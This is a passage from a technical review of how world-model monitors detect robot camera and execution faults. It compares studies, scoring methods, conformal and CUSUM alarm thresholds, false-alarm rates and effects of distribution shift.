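With the wrist camera, removing the commands lowered the detection rate from 95.6% to 83.4%. Detections of the camera freeze fell from 9 of 10 to 2 of 10, and detections of execution mismatch fell from 20 of 20 to 11 of 20. These two faults make up 30 of the 320 failed runs but account for 16 of the 42 lost detections. The version without commands gained three detections on other faults. Both versions detected blood over the image every time.

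With the fixed camera, the overall detection rate was 46.2% with the commands and 46.9% without them, but the results for individual fault types changed much more. Without the commands, the monitor missed eight more of the ten camera freezes and all 12 of the slipping rings it had caught with them. However, it caught 81 of the 120 needle-pickup failures, up from 52.

### Why commands matter when each frame looks normal

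A model without commands has to allow for everything the robot might have been told to do. Its prediction is therefore an average over the possible commands:

p(image | history) = Σₐ p(a | history) × p(image | history, a)

Here, a is a command, and p(a | history) is how often the robot would issue it after that sequence of images. An image covered in blood is unlikely after any command, so its average probability over commands is also low, and the monitor can detect the blood without knowing which command was issued.

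A frozen image is harder to detect without the command, because an unchanged image is normal when the robot has been told to stay still. Suppose the robot stays still at 30% of comparable moments in the training data, and the model gives an unchanged image a probability of 0.9 after a command to stay still and 0.01 after a command to move. Without the command, the probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.28, which is too high to suggest a fault. If the model's input includes the command to move, the probability falls to 0.01.

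Execution mismatch works the same way. If the instrument moves 6 millimetres after a command to move 4, the new image matches what a working robot would show after a command to move 6, so the check can detect the error only by using the command.

The formula may also explain why the version without commands still caught most failures. If the earlier images make the next command almost certain, knowing the command adds little. This will often be true of a robot that chooses its commands from its camera images, at least while everything is working.

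The formula may also explain the improvement in the fixed view. When the policy makes a mistake, the robot correctly carries out an unusual command. A model given the command predicts the unusual movement, so the score stays low. A model without the command assigns that movement a low probability because p(a | history) is small. Removing the commands raised detections of the policy's own mistakes from 18 to 37 of 90 in the fixed view but lowered detections from 79 to 73 in the wrist view, so this explanation is incomplete. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

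### Commands in monitors trained on failures

Foresight, Zhang and colleagues' detector, also makes predictions from the commands, but it classifies the predictions instead of comparing them with the real images. Training the classifier therefore requires collecting failed runs.

Zhang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing scores 0.5.

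| Simulated benchmark | Average length in steps | Foresight | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, tabletop tasks | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long, tasks with at least eight stages | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, household tasks | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Foresight's advantage is smaller when measured by AUC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It scored 0.84 against 0.83 on ManiSkill-Long and 0.76 against 0.72 on BEHAVIOR-1K. On LIBERO-Long, it scored 0.89, lower than the 0.91 of a competitor that reads the policy's internal signals.

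Zhang and colleagues also compared two classifier inputs, the latent of the observed image and the latent predicted from the next commands. They argue that the observed latent mostly encodes what is in view, while the predicted latent also reflects the robot's intended actions. Their argument concerns failed tasks, but the same reasoning explains the camera-freeze result.

A classifier trained on one policy's failures may not work for another policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with two policies, π0.5 and ACT. A classifier trained on π0.5 runs reached an AUC of 0.94 on ACT runs, but one trained on ACT runs reached only 0.56 on π0.5 runs, little better than guessing. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a mistake, for example by picking up a second object and then returning to the one it missed. ACT's runs contain little of this behaviour, so a classifier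 trained on them may treat a recovery as a failure. A monitor trained only on successful runs needs no failure labels, but it could make the same mistake if those runs contained no recoveries.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the commands contribute to a similar monitor, ReAP, which predicts the latent that will follow the robot's next few movements and estimates the risk that the task will fail. With the correct commands, its predictor had a balanced accuracy of 0.764 on simulated tabletop tasks. This fell to 0.665 when they substituted commands from another run of the same task, and to 0.603 when they retrained the predictor with every command set to zero.

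These drops overstate how much the whole monitor depends on commands. ReAP also has a detector that estimates risk from the current image alone. That detector scored 0.744, and adding the predictor raised the score only to 0.770. The larger benefit was earlier warning, with the combined monitor's first alarm coming on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 45% for the image detector alone. These averages count a missed failure as 100%.

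Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested camera faults. Their monitors might detect a frozen camera if the robot's behaviour started to resemble a failed task, but they do not compare the new image with the predicted one.

### The position of the camera

In Huang and colleagues' tests, switching from the wrist camera to the fixed camera reduced detections far more than removing the commands did. The wrist camera caught 306 failures and the fixed camera caught 148. Both did well on tissue retraction, where the fixed camera caught all 40 failures, but on the other three tasks the fixed camera caught 108 of 280.

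The wrist camera caught all 20 cases of execution mismatch, and the fixed camera caught only two. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrist camera's closer view of the instrument and the object it is handling. The camera's movement may also matter, because a wrist camera moves with the arm. An incorrect movement therefore shifts most of its picture, but changes only the part of the fixed camera's picture that contains the instrument. The fixed camera still caught every freeze, perhaps because an instrument that doesn't move at all differs more from the prediction than one that moves slightly too far.

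Adding the second camera hardly helped. The detection rate was 95.6% with the wrist camera alone and 96.2% when an alarm from either camera counted. When both cameras had to raise an alarm, the rate fell to 45.6%. A single model trained on both views had a detection rate of 73.1%, so giving a model more images can make detection worse.

The fixed view benefited more from a different kind of score. Huang and colleagues added a monitor that ignores the commands and measures how unusual each observation is. When an alarm from either monitor counted as a detection, fixed-view detection rose from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs. The added monitor was particularly good at detecting unfamiliar starting positions, catching 19 of 20, while the world model had caught three. A world model can miss these because the object starts in the unusual place. Its position is already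 part of the history, so the next image follows normally from it.

In surgery, a hospital may not be able to put a camera on the instrument's wrist, and Huang and colleagues say that clinical use may require other placements, including the view from an endoscope. They did not test an endoscope, but their fixed-camera results suggest that the wrist camera's detection rate may not hold for one.

### Three scores from the same model

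The choice of score had an even larger effect. Huang and colleagues applied three scores to the same trained world model. They also recalculated the results using thresholds they chose afterwards to allow false alarms in 5% of each task's successful runs.

| Score | Wrist camera | Fixed camera | Wrist camera, 5% false alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse transport | 95.6% | 46.2% | 96.9% |
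| Prediction error | 19.7% | 23.4% | 29.1% |
| Predictive uncertainty | 4.1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |

The last column shows that badly chosen thresholds cannot explain most of the gap. The results for individual tasks partly support Huang and colleagues' explanation that prediction error penalises normal variation. With the wrist camera, prediction error caught 33 of the 40 tissue-retraction failures but only 30 of the 280 failures in other tasks. The policy succeeded in all 20 undisturbed tissue-retraction runs, so normal runs of this task may vary less.

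Prediction error was also at a disadvantage because they obtained the single prediction by starting the flow from a noise vector of all zeros. A model trained directly to minimise prediction error, like Ward and colleagues', might have done better.

Li and colleagues describe a further problem with adding up errors over a whole latent. Suppose a latent has 200 numbers, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The sum of the squared errors averages 200 and typically varies by about 20. A fault that moves the latent by 3 units in one direction adds only 9 to the average, which this variation easily hides. If the direction were known, the monitor could measure only the error along it, and the fault would shift that error by three standard deviations.

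Li and colleagues use the robot's commands to decide which part of the prediction error to measure. They calculate how the predicted latent would change if the robot carried out each command slightly differently, for example by rotating or shortening the movement, and measure only the error that such changes could produce. For the weakest faults in their tests, total prediction error had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.60, close to guessing. Except where every method did well, their score beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21.

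They also found that a weakened motor can reduce the prediction error, because the robot moves less and the next image is easier to predict. The faults they studied affected movement rather than the camera, and the method requires engineers to specify the possible changes in advance.

It is less clear why predictive uncertainty did so badly. It was Ward and colleagues' best score. Several differences between the studies could explain the opposite rankings:

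- The two uncertainty scores were not identical. Ward and colleagues' model outputs a standard deviation directly, whereas the futures that Huang and colleagues sampled could all be similar even in an unfamiliar situation.
- Ward and colleagues suggest that some of the uncertainty came from measurements of the robot's own state, which Huang and colleagues' world model did not use.
- Ward and colleagues counted alarms that came before the failure began, but Huang and colleagues did not. This favours uncertainty in Ward and colleagues' test, because the score could rise before the cable fell.
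- Ward and colleagues set their threshold to allow false alarms in about 15% of normal runs, compared with 5% for Huang and colleagues.

The last difference can explain only part of the result, since the uncertainty score also failed when Huang and colleagues adjusted the thresholds afterwards. Nobody has yet run both versions of the score on the same failures. A simpler reason to distrust the score for a frozen camera is that it does not use the new image, and it detected none of the ten freezes with either camera.

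### How quickly a frozen camera has to be caught

The monitor took longer to detect a freeze than most other failures. In Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera tests, the average delay was 1.70 seconds for a freeze and 0.07 seconds for blood over the image. Their model uses a window of eight frames, or about 0.8 seconds on the real robot, so at least one alarm must have come when every image in the window was already frozen. Without the commands, a model would then have little basis for predicting movement.

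Whether a delay of 1.70 seconds is short enough depends on how soon the robot starts to misbehave. Suh and colleagues counted time in simulation steps of 0.05 seconds. Converted to seconds, their results show that the commands stayed close to normal for about one second of a wrist-camera freeze and had gone wrong by 2.5 to 4 seconds. The 1.70-second delay falls between these times, but the comparison is rough because the robots and tasks were different.

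Missing a freeze can have serious consequences. Suh and colleagues compared frozen and black wrist images, with the fault present from the start of the task. With one policy, the robot disturbed other objects in 42.7% of runs with a frozen image and 5.3% with a black one, and it applied a large force for several steps in 36% and 0% of runs, respectively. With the other policy, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 82% of runs with a frozen image and 3.3% with a black one.

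They repeated part of the experiment on a real robot that put a block in a bowl. The robot succeeded in all ten runs with working cameras, nine with the fixed camera blacked out, and five with the fixed camera frozen. It failed every time the wrist camera was blacked out or frozen. The wrist camera therefore mattered more to the policy in this test, and it was also more useful to Huang and colleagues' monitor.

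Huang and colleagues accept that a dedicated check may be enough to detect a frozen camera, without a world model. At ten frames per second, software that looks for two identical frames in a row could raise an alarm after a tenth of a second. Electronic noise makes a real camera's images differ slightly even when the scene is still, so exact repeats should be rare in normal operation. The world model is more useful for faults such as execution mismatch, where the images keep changing and a check for repeated frames would miss the fault.

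### Other tests with deliberate camera faults

Few other studies measure how often an action-conditioned model detects a deliberately introduced camera fault. Ho and colleagues tested on videos that included glare and blur, but they treated these as difficult viewing conditions rather than faults and assumed the camera's observations were free of noise.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of sensor faults in simulated driving and navigation: random noise, glare, shaking, colour distortion, delays and a partly covered view. The Bayesian surprise of its action-conditioned model increased with the strength of the noise.

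To decide which sensors to ignore, the software compares different combinations of sensors and uses the one that produces the least surprise. Some sensors were randomly withheld during training to prepare the model for missing ones. In the driving tests, as many as five sensors failed at once, but at least one always kept working. The method generally preserved the vehicle's performance better than the alternatives tested. Performance was measured by the reward the vehicle earned, so the results do not include a detection rate or a false alarm rate for any fault.

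For a vehicle with only one sensor, the method instead clears the model's memory, encodes and reconstructs the current image, and rejects the image if the reconstruction is poor. Clearing the memory removes the earlier images and the commands. The check can still identify an image full of noise, but a clean image several seconds old should pass.

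## How is the alarm threshold set?

A monitor's score rises and falls during every run, including successful ones, so engineers have to decide what score triggers an alarm. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) describes this choice for autonomous vehicles. Small thresholds cause many false alarms when measurements are noisy, while larger ones can let attackers avoid detection by keeping their changes small.

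Engineers can calculate the threshold from an assumed error distribution or take it from the scores of successful runs. Neither approach needs examples of faults.

### Standard deviations and the chi-square test

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the error e exceeds its normal average μ by k standard deviations:

e > μ + kσ

Suppose the threshold is set k standard deviations above the mean error for normal frames, and k is 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, a normal frame has a 0.135% chance of exceeding the threshold. At ten frames per second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so about 49 normal frames an hour would exceed it. If the errors do not follow a bell curve, as many as 10% of normal frames could exceed it.

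A prediction error usually consists of several numbers, and these may vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Its square is

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where r is the list of errors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each error varies and how closely each pair moves together. Suppose a monitor predicts the horizontal positions of two landmarks. Each error has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 because vibration shifts both landmarks the same way. If both errors are +2, the squared distance is 4.2. If one is +2 and the other is −2, it is 80, because vibration hardly ever moves the landmarks in opposite directions.

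When the errors follow a bell curve in every direction, z follows a chi-square distribution. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give the threshold that produces any chosen false alarm rate A:

threshold = 2 P⁻¹(m/2, 1 − A)

Here m is the number of measurements and P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularized incomplete gamma function, which standard statistics software can calculate. For two measurements, the formula simplifies to −2 ln A. A rate of 1% gives a threshold of 9.2, so the errors in opposite directions raise an alarm but the shared error does not.

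The 1% false alarm probability applies to each check, so false alarms occur on average once every 1/A checks. In this example, that is every 100 checks, or every ten seconds at ten frames per second. To get one false alarm per hour, A would need to be 1/36,000, which would raise the threshold to 21.

Murguia and Ruths derive these results for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Learned latents fit these assumptions less well. A latent of 2,048 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few dozen runs. The threshold also depends on the rarest errors in normal operation, where an assumed distribution is least reliable.

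### Adding up small errors

A test that looks at one frame at a time will miss a fault that makes every frame slightly wrong. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over time. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it to detect false sensor readings in a simulated pair of water tanks:

S₀ = 0

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + rₖ − δ)

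At each step, the test adds the new error r to the running total S and subtracts a fixed allowance δ. The total cannot fall below zero. When the total exceeds a threshold, the test raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

With an allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 5, an error of 2.5 adds 1 to the total at every step. The total reaches 5 at the fifth step and exceeds it at the sixth, which triggers the alarm. An error of 1.4 is smaller than the allowance, so the total stays at zero and never triggers the alarm.

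| Errors | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 at every step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (alarm) |
| 1.4 at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 once, then 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows an isolated spike whose effect on the test gradually fades. A single-frame threshold high enough to avoid an alarm on this spike would also miss a constant error of 2.5. However, CUSUM is slow when the error barely exceeds the allowance. A constant error of 1.6 would take 51 steps to raise an alarm.

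The allowance must be larger than the average normal error, or the total will keep growing during normal operation and eventually cross any threshold. Murguia and Ruths apply CUSUM to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which averages m in normal operation, so their allowance must be greater than m. An allowance much larger than m can hide real faults.

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) notes that no simple formula gives the CUSUM threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths approximate it numerically. They divide the range between zero and the threshold into small intervals and calculate the probability of moving from each interval to every other. These probabilities give the average number of steps before a false alarm, and the engineer adjusts the threshold until that number is acceptable. The calculation assumes that successive values are independent.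 Errors in a robot's camera predictions are often not independent, because an object that is hard to predict may stay in view for many frames. CUSUM would add up those errors, and the false alarm rate would be higher than calculated.

Smoothing has a similar effect to CUSUM. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) compares CUSUM with an exponentially weighted moving average:

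Gₙ = β rₙ + (1 − β) Gₙ₋₁

A smaller β gives more weight to past errors. With β = 0.2 and independent errors, smoothing cuts the standard deviation of normal noise to a third, so a small but lasting increase stands out more clearly. However, the smoothed error also responds more slowly, taking 11 frames after a fault begins to complete 90% of its rise.

The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) uses two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty about the next actions. It adds up each score over a sliding window, because robot policies can often cope with a brief unfamiliar view, and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. This cannot cause more false alarms than either score would alone, but it misses any failure that pushes only one score over its threshold.

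### Calibrating on successful runs

Conformal calibration takes the threshold from the ranked scores of successful runs, so it does not require the scores to follow any particular distribution. Huang and colleagues used it for their surgical robot in four steps:

1. Record N successful runs that were not used to train the model.
2. Find the highest score in each run, Mⱼ = maxₜ sⱼ(t), where sⱼ(t) is the score of run j at time t.
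3. Sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a target false alarm rate α and set the threshold to the peak in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The threshold for each task is based on 19 successful runs, with α set to 5%. When the peaks from these runs are sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is at position 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the highest peak. If a new successful run is just like the 19 earlier ones, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold, which gives the 5% guarantee.

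With 18 runs, the position would be 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 peaks, so no finite threshold meets the target. The smallest false alarm rate that N runs can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a target of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs. Ward and colleagues used seven runs to set the threshold in their cable experiment. That number cannot guarantee a rate below 12.5%, which may be why they aimed for about 15%.

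Using only the peak of each run avoids treating neighbouring frames as independent examples. These frames resemble each other, so 19 runs of 500 frames each provide fewer than 9,500 independent examples. A threshold based on peaks also limits the chance of any false alarm during a run, however many frames the run contains.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration runs and later runs can be reordered without changing their joint probability. A change in lighting or equipment can break this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, not the share of faults the monitor will catch.

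Huang and colleagues calibrated the threshold on runs by the robot's policy rather than on the human demonstrations used for training. The median peak score was 2.2–8.4% lower in the policy's runs than in the demonstrations, and the peaks varied less, so thresholds set from the demonstrations would not have matched the policy's behaviour.

### What a 5% target guarantees

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A particular set of 19 runs can give a much higher or lower rate. If all 19 runs are unusually smooth, the highest peak will be low and later runs will often exceed it.

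For continuous scores, the true false alarm rate is above 10% only if all 19 calibration peaks fall within the lowest 90% of normal peaks. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%, so roughly one calibration set in seven produces a monitor with more than twice the intended 5% false alarm rate. The true rate is above 5% for about 38% of calibration sets.

The risk grows when each task has its own threshold. With four independently calibrated tasks, as in the surgical study, the probability that at least one has an actual false alarm rate above 10% is about 44%. Using two cameras also weakens the guarantee. Each camera has its own 5% limit, so if an alarm from either one stops the robot, the combined false alarm rate is only guaranteed to be at most 10%.

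More calibration runs reduce the variation. With 99 runs, a 5% target puts the threshold at the fifth-highest peak, and the probability of a true rate above 10% falls to about 2.5%. Engineers who want to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 5% need at least 59 runs, with the threshold at the highest peak.

Huang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of calibration runs by randomly dividing the successful runs into calibration and test sets 500 times, keeping the model and the failures fixed. The wrist-camera detection rate averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Most failures evidently scored well above any threshold these runs would produce.

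### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the most unpredictable part of a task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) argues that such a threshold doesn't account for how scores normally change during a run. Suppose a robot's normal score averages 2 while the arm moves freely and 8 while it touches an object, with peaks slightly above 10. A constant threshold would have to be above those peaks, so the monitor would miss a fault that raises the free-movement score from 2 to 7.

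Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, calculate a separate limit for each time step. They divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score μₜ at each time and a scale w(t), which can be constant or can reflect how widely the scores vary at that time. For each run j in the second group, they find its largest scaled excess over the average:

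Dⱼ = maxₜ (sⱼ(t) − μₜ) / w(t)

They set h to the 1 − α quantile of these values, and the limit at time t is

μₜ + h w(t)

If h is 1.2 and w is 1 during free movement and 2 during contact, the limits are 3.2 and 10.4 respectively. The monitor now detects the free-movement score of 7 because it is above 3.2. As with a constant threshold, the target false alarm rate applies to the whole run.

Splitting the calibration runs makes a shortage of data worse. Half of 19 runs, for example, is too few to choose an h that guarantees a 5% false alarm rate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses the ordinary quantile without the conformal correction for small samples, so it describes its false alarm level as approximate.

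Because the limit depends on the time since the run began, it can also be too low when a robot reaches the object later than usual. The robot's normal contact score is then compared with the limit for free movement. If this happens in the calibration runs, h has to increase, which raises the limit throughout the run.

Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of threshold on the same runs. They took the shape of the time-varying thresholds from the human demonstrations. The table includes their main score and two others, one that measures how unusual an observation is and one that measures uncertainty in the robot's next actions.

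| Score | Constant: detection | Constant: false alarms | Time-varying: detection | Time-varying: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse transport, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Inverse transport, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% | 50.6% | 5.0% |
| Unusual observations, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% | 65.3% | 1.2% |
| Uncertainty in actions | 29.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

For the main detector, the time-varying limit reduced false alarms from two to none in 80 successful runs, but it missed 26 more failures. The increase in missed failures is much stronger evidence than the drop in false alarms, because with 80 runs, two false alarms are compatible with a true rate of about 0.7% to 8.7%, and none with a rate of up to about 4.6%. The time-varying limit helped slightly with unusual observations, but it made the action score trigger more alarms on successful runs than on failed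 ones. A limit that changes over time may suit tasks with regular timing, but engineers should first test it against a constant threshold.

### An alarm rule without a hand-set threshold

Zollicoffer and colleagues compare the model's Bayesian surprise with a limit that the model calculates for each frame. Their rule treats a frame as normal if

KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ] ≤ KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | h₀) ] − KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ q(zₜ | h₀, oₜ) ]

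The left side is the surprise, which measures how far the new image o moves the model from the prediction it made using its memory h. On the right side, h₀ is an empty memory. The first term on that side measures how far the model's full belief is from a guess made with neither memory nor image, and the second measures how far that belief is from a guess based on the image alone. The right side therefore measures how much the image helps a model that has no memory. The monitor raises an alarm when the surprise is greater than this benefit.

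Suppose again that the latent is one number and every belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each KL divergence is half the squared distance between two averages. If the full belief is centred on 3, the guess without any information on 0, and the guess from the image alone on 2.5, the limit is 4.5 − 0.125, or about 4.4. If the memory predicts 2.8, the surprise is 0.02, which is below the limit, so the frame is normal. If it predicts −1, the surprise is 8, which is above the limit, so the monitor raises an alarm.

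The limit can also be negative. If the value from the image alone were −1, the limit would be 4.5 − 8 = −3.5. A KL divergence is never negative, so the monitor would raise an alarm whatever the memory had predicted.

The rule relies on training to make the surprise small in familiar situations. Early in training, new frames violate the inequality because the model cannot yet predict them. Once the model has learned to use its memory, normal frames should rarely violate it. Unlike conformal calibration, the rule does not guarantee a false alarm rate, and it has no setting the operator can adjust if there are too many alarms.

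Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal versions of a small grid world, four Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. They then placed the agents in altered versions without retraining and recorded 300 episodes of each. They compared the inequality with their pixel error score, whose threshold they tuned for each environment, and with RIQN, which combines five separate predictors and applies CUSUM to their errors. The table shows false positive rates in the unaltered environments.

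| Environment | KL inequality | Tuned pixel error | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | At most 1% | 3% | 52% |
| Atari games | At most 1% | At most 4% | 17–43% |
| Simulated robots | At most 1% | At most 1% on average | 27.5% on average |

The inequality was the fastest method in 10 of the 12 altered Atari games. When the researchers changed the characters' bodies in a boxing game, it raised an alarm almost immediately, compared with about 6 steps for pixel error and 509 for RIQN. On the simulated robots, it was the fastest in only 7 of 24 altered tasks and tied for fastest in another. RIQN and pixel error were each fastest in 8. RIQN's speed came with false positive rates of at least 5% and as high as 68%. Pixel error was sometimes faster than the inequality without such high false positive rates, but its threshold had been tuned in a way that would be impossible for a fault nobody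 had anticipated.

Added noise was the change most like a sensor anomaly. The inequality detected strong noise within four steps on average for all four robots, but weak noise took between 9 and 25 steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues distinguish their permanent changes from one-off sensor errors, so the results do not show how well it detects a brief camera fault.

The rule also depends on the type of model. With a transformer, the false positive rate stayed at or below 1%, but detecting invisible cars took more than eight steps on average instead of happening almost immediately. The inequality requires latent distributions, so it cannot be calculated for a diffusion model that generates images directly.

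Another experiment in the grid world showed that the monitor still needed representative training data, even without a threshold. The agent had learned to walk from the left side of a room to a goal on the right. After the researchers disabled the goal, the monitor raised alarms at ordinary views around an open door that the agent had seldom seen in training. Its accuracy was 49%, compared with 91% when the agent had trained from both sides of the room.

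### False alarms in daily use

A false alarm rate that looks low in a test can be a nuisance in practice, because faults are usually rare. Suppose a group of robots completes 1,000 runs a day, and one run has a camera fault. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will usually catch the fault, but it will also raise about 50 false alarms a day, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real.

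Published tests can give the opposite impression because they contain so many failures. In Huang and colleagues' test, 320 of the 400 runs were failures. Their wrist-camera detector raised 306 correct alarms, plus two false ones in the 80 runs without failures, a false alarm rate of 2.5%. At that rate, it would raise about 25 false alarms for each true one in the 1,000 daily runs.

In this example, false alarms would be as common as true ones if the false alarm rate were about 0.1%. A conformal guarantee at that level requires more than 1,000 successful calibration runs for each threshold. Engineers could instead use the alarm to start a second check that uses fewer resources, such as testing for repeated frames or having the robot make a small movement.

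How often false alarms occur also depends on whether the false alarm rate is per frame, per run or per hour. At 5% per run, a robot that completes a 30-second task 120 times an hour will have false alarms in about six runs every hour. If each run lasts an hour, it will have one about every 20 hours. A rate of 5% per frame is far worse, because a run with hundreds of frames will almost certainly include a false alarm.

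*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a good score can be misleading. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of approaching failure in the internal activity of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. In simulated runs with part of the image covered, the classifier distinguished the steps just before a failure from other steps with an AUC of 0.972. They then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with unaltered images. The classifier still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings in each of those runs, the fewest of the six versions they tested.

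One limitation of the warning count is that Mahato and Ren used the same runs to set the threshold and count the warnings. Another is that OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 tasks with unaltered images, so some warnings may have preceded real failures. Even so, the result shows why AUC is not enough. AUC measures how well the scores rank failures above normal behaviour, but the number of interruptions depends on the highest normal scores and how often they occur.

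A threshold set in advance usually performs worse than the best one chosen afterwards. Rolland and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Their best method tracks objects and compares their paths with those in successful demonstrations. On two sets of robot tasks, it scored 0.75 and 0.72 with the best possible threshold, and 0.68 and 0.64 with a threshold calibrated in advance.

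Zhang and colleagues tried several target false alarm rates and reported the balanced accuracy for the one that worked best. They did the same for the competing methods, so the comparison is fair. But choosing the best target requires knowing which test runs failed, and an engineer setting up a new robot would not know this. The balanced accuracies of 0.78 to 0.94 are therefore probably somewhat higher than a user should expect.

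### The delay before an alarm

Raising the threshold usually delays the alarm, because the score takes longer to reach it. Using more past frames can also delay the alarm. In tests by Huang and colleagues on 145 failures that every version of their detector caught, the average delay rose from 0.63 seconds with one past frame to 0.84 seconds with eight. Predicting further ahead had no consistent effect, with average delays between 0.53 and 0.93 seconds.

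The average detection delay can be misleading when it includes only detected failures. If a higher threshold makes the monitor miss all but the most obvious failures, the average delay may fall even though the monitor is worse. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run also has a very short delay. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore ranks detection times only for methods that catch at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm in at least 40% of successful runs.

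In simulations by Xu and colleagues, STAC, a method that looks for inconsistencies between a robot's successive action plans, usually raised the alarm later than the average time a successful run took to finish. Those alarms counted as correct detections, but they came too late to help.

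## What happens when deployment differs from training?

A threshold calibrated on 19 successful runs reflects the conditions during those runs. Later, the light may change, the gripper pads may wear down, or someone may update the arm's control software. Any such difference between deployment and the training or calibration data is a distribution shift, which can cause false alarms or hide a fault.

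### Appearance, dynamics and behaviour

A shift in appearance, such as new lighting, a repainted wall or an object of a different colour, may cause the encoder to produce latents unlike any in training. The predictor then has to extrapolate, so its error can grow even though the camera and robot are working correctly.

A shift in dynamics changes how the robot responds to a command. In the earlier turning example, suppose worn wheels turn the robot at 9 degrees per second instead of the commanded 10. The scene moves by 3.2 pixels per frame, but the model predicts 3.6. After one second, the forecast is off by about 11 pixels. A heavier load or a slippery floor has a similar effect.

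A shift in behaviour comes from a new policy or a new human operator. The images look familiar and the robot responds normally, but it receives commands that were rare in the training data, such as faster movements or a different way of approaching an object.

It isn't always clear whether a change is a harmless shift or a fault. Beddow and colleagues slowed a crane's motor to 75% of its normal speed and counted this as an anomaly. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) scaled a simulated robot's movements down to 70% and treated this as ordinary wear, during which their monitor should keep working. Engineers have to decide which changes should trigger an alarm, because they can't determine this from normal recordings alone.

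Training on more varied data can reduce the prediction errors caused by faults as well as those caused by deployment conditions. Suppose a model is trained on robots that carry out between 50% and 150% of a commanded turn. If a robot's wheels are worn, the model can infer the wear from the last few frames and correct its prediction. But if the camera then freezes, the recent frames show no movement, which looks like a very weak motor. The model may predict that the image will move 1.8 pixels per frame instead of 3.6, so the freeze produces half the error.

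### How much a small shift matters

Suppose the peak scores of normal runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that 5% of these runs exceed is about 11.64. If new lighting adds 1 to the mean, the threshold is 0.64 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 26% of normal runs trigger an alarm. A fleet completing 1,000 runs a day would have about 260 false alarms instead of 50. If the lighting raises the standard deviation to 1.5 without changing the mean, the false alarm rate is about 14%.

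Shifts can also lower the scores. Suppose runs with a certain fault have a mean peak of 12.5 and the same standard deviation, so the monitor catches 80% of them. If the robot moves to a plainer room where every score is 1 lower, the detection rate falls to 44%. The false alarm rate also falls, to 0.4%, so someone who tracked only false alarms would think the monitor had improved.

### Recoloured blocks and altered friction

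Ward and colleagues tested shifts in appearance and dynamics in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a matching slot. They trained their world model on 1,028 normal runs with a blue block. They then recorded 512 runs in each of four changed conditions: an orange block, a green block, a block with half the friction, and a block with no friction. The model's uncertainty was generally higher in all four conditions than in normal runs.

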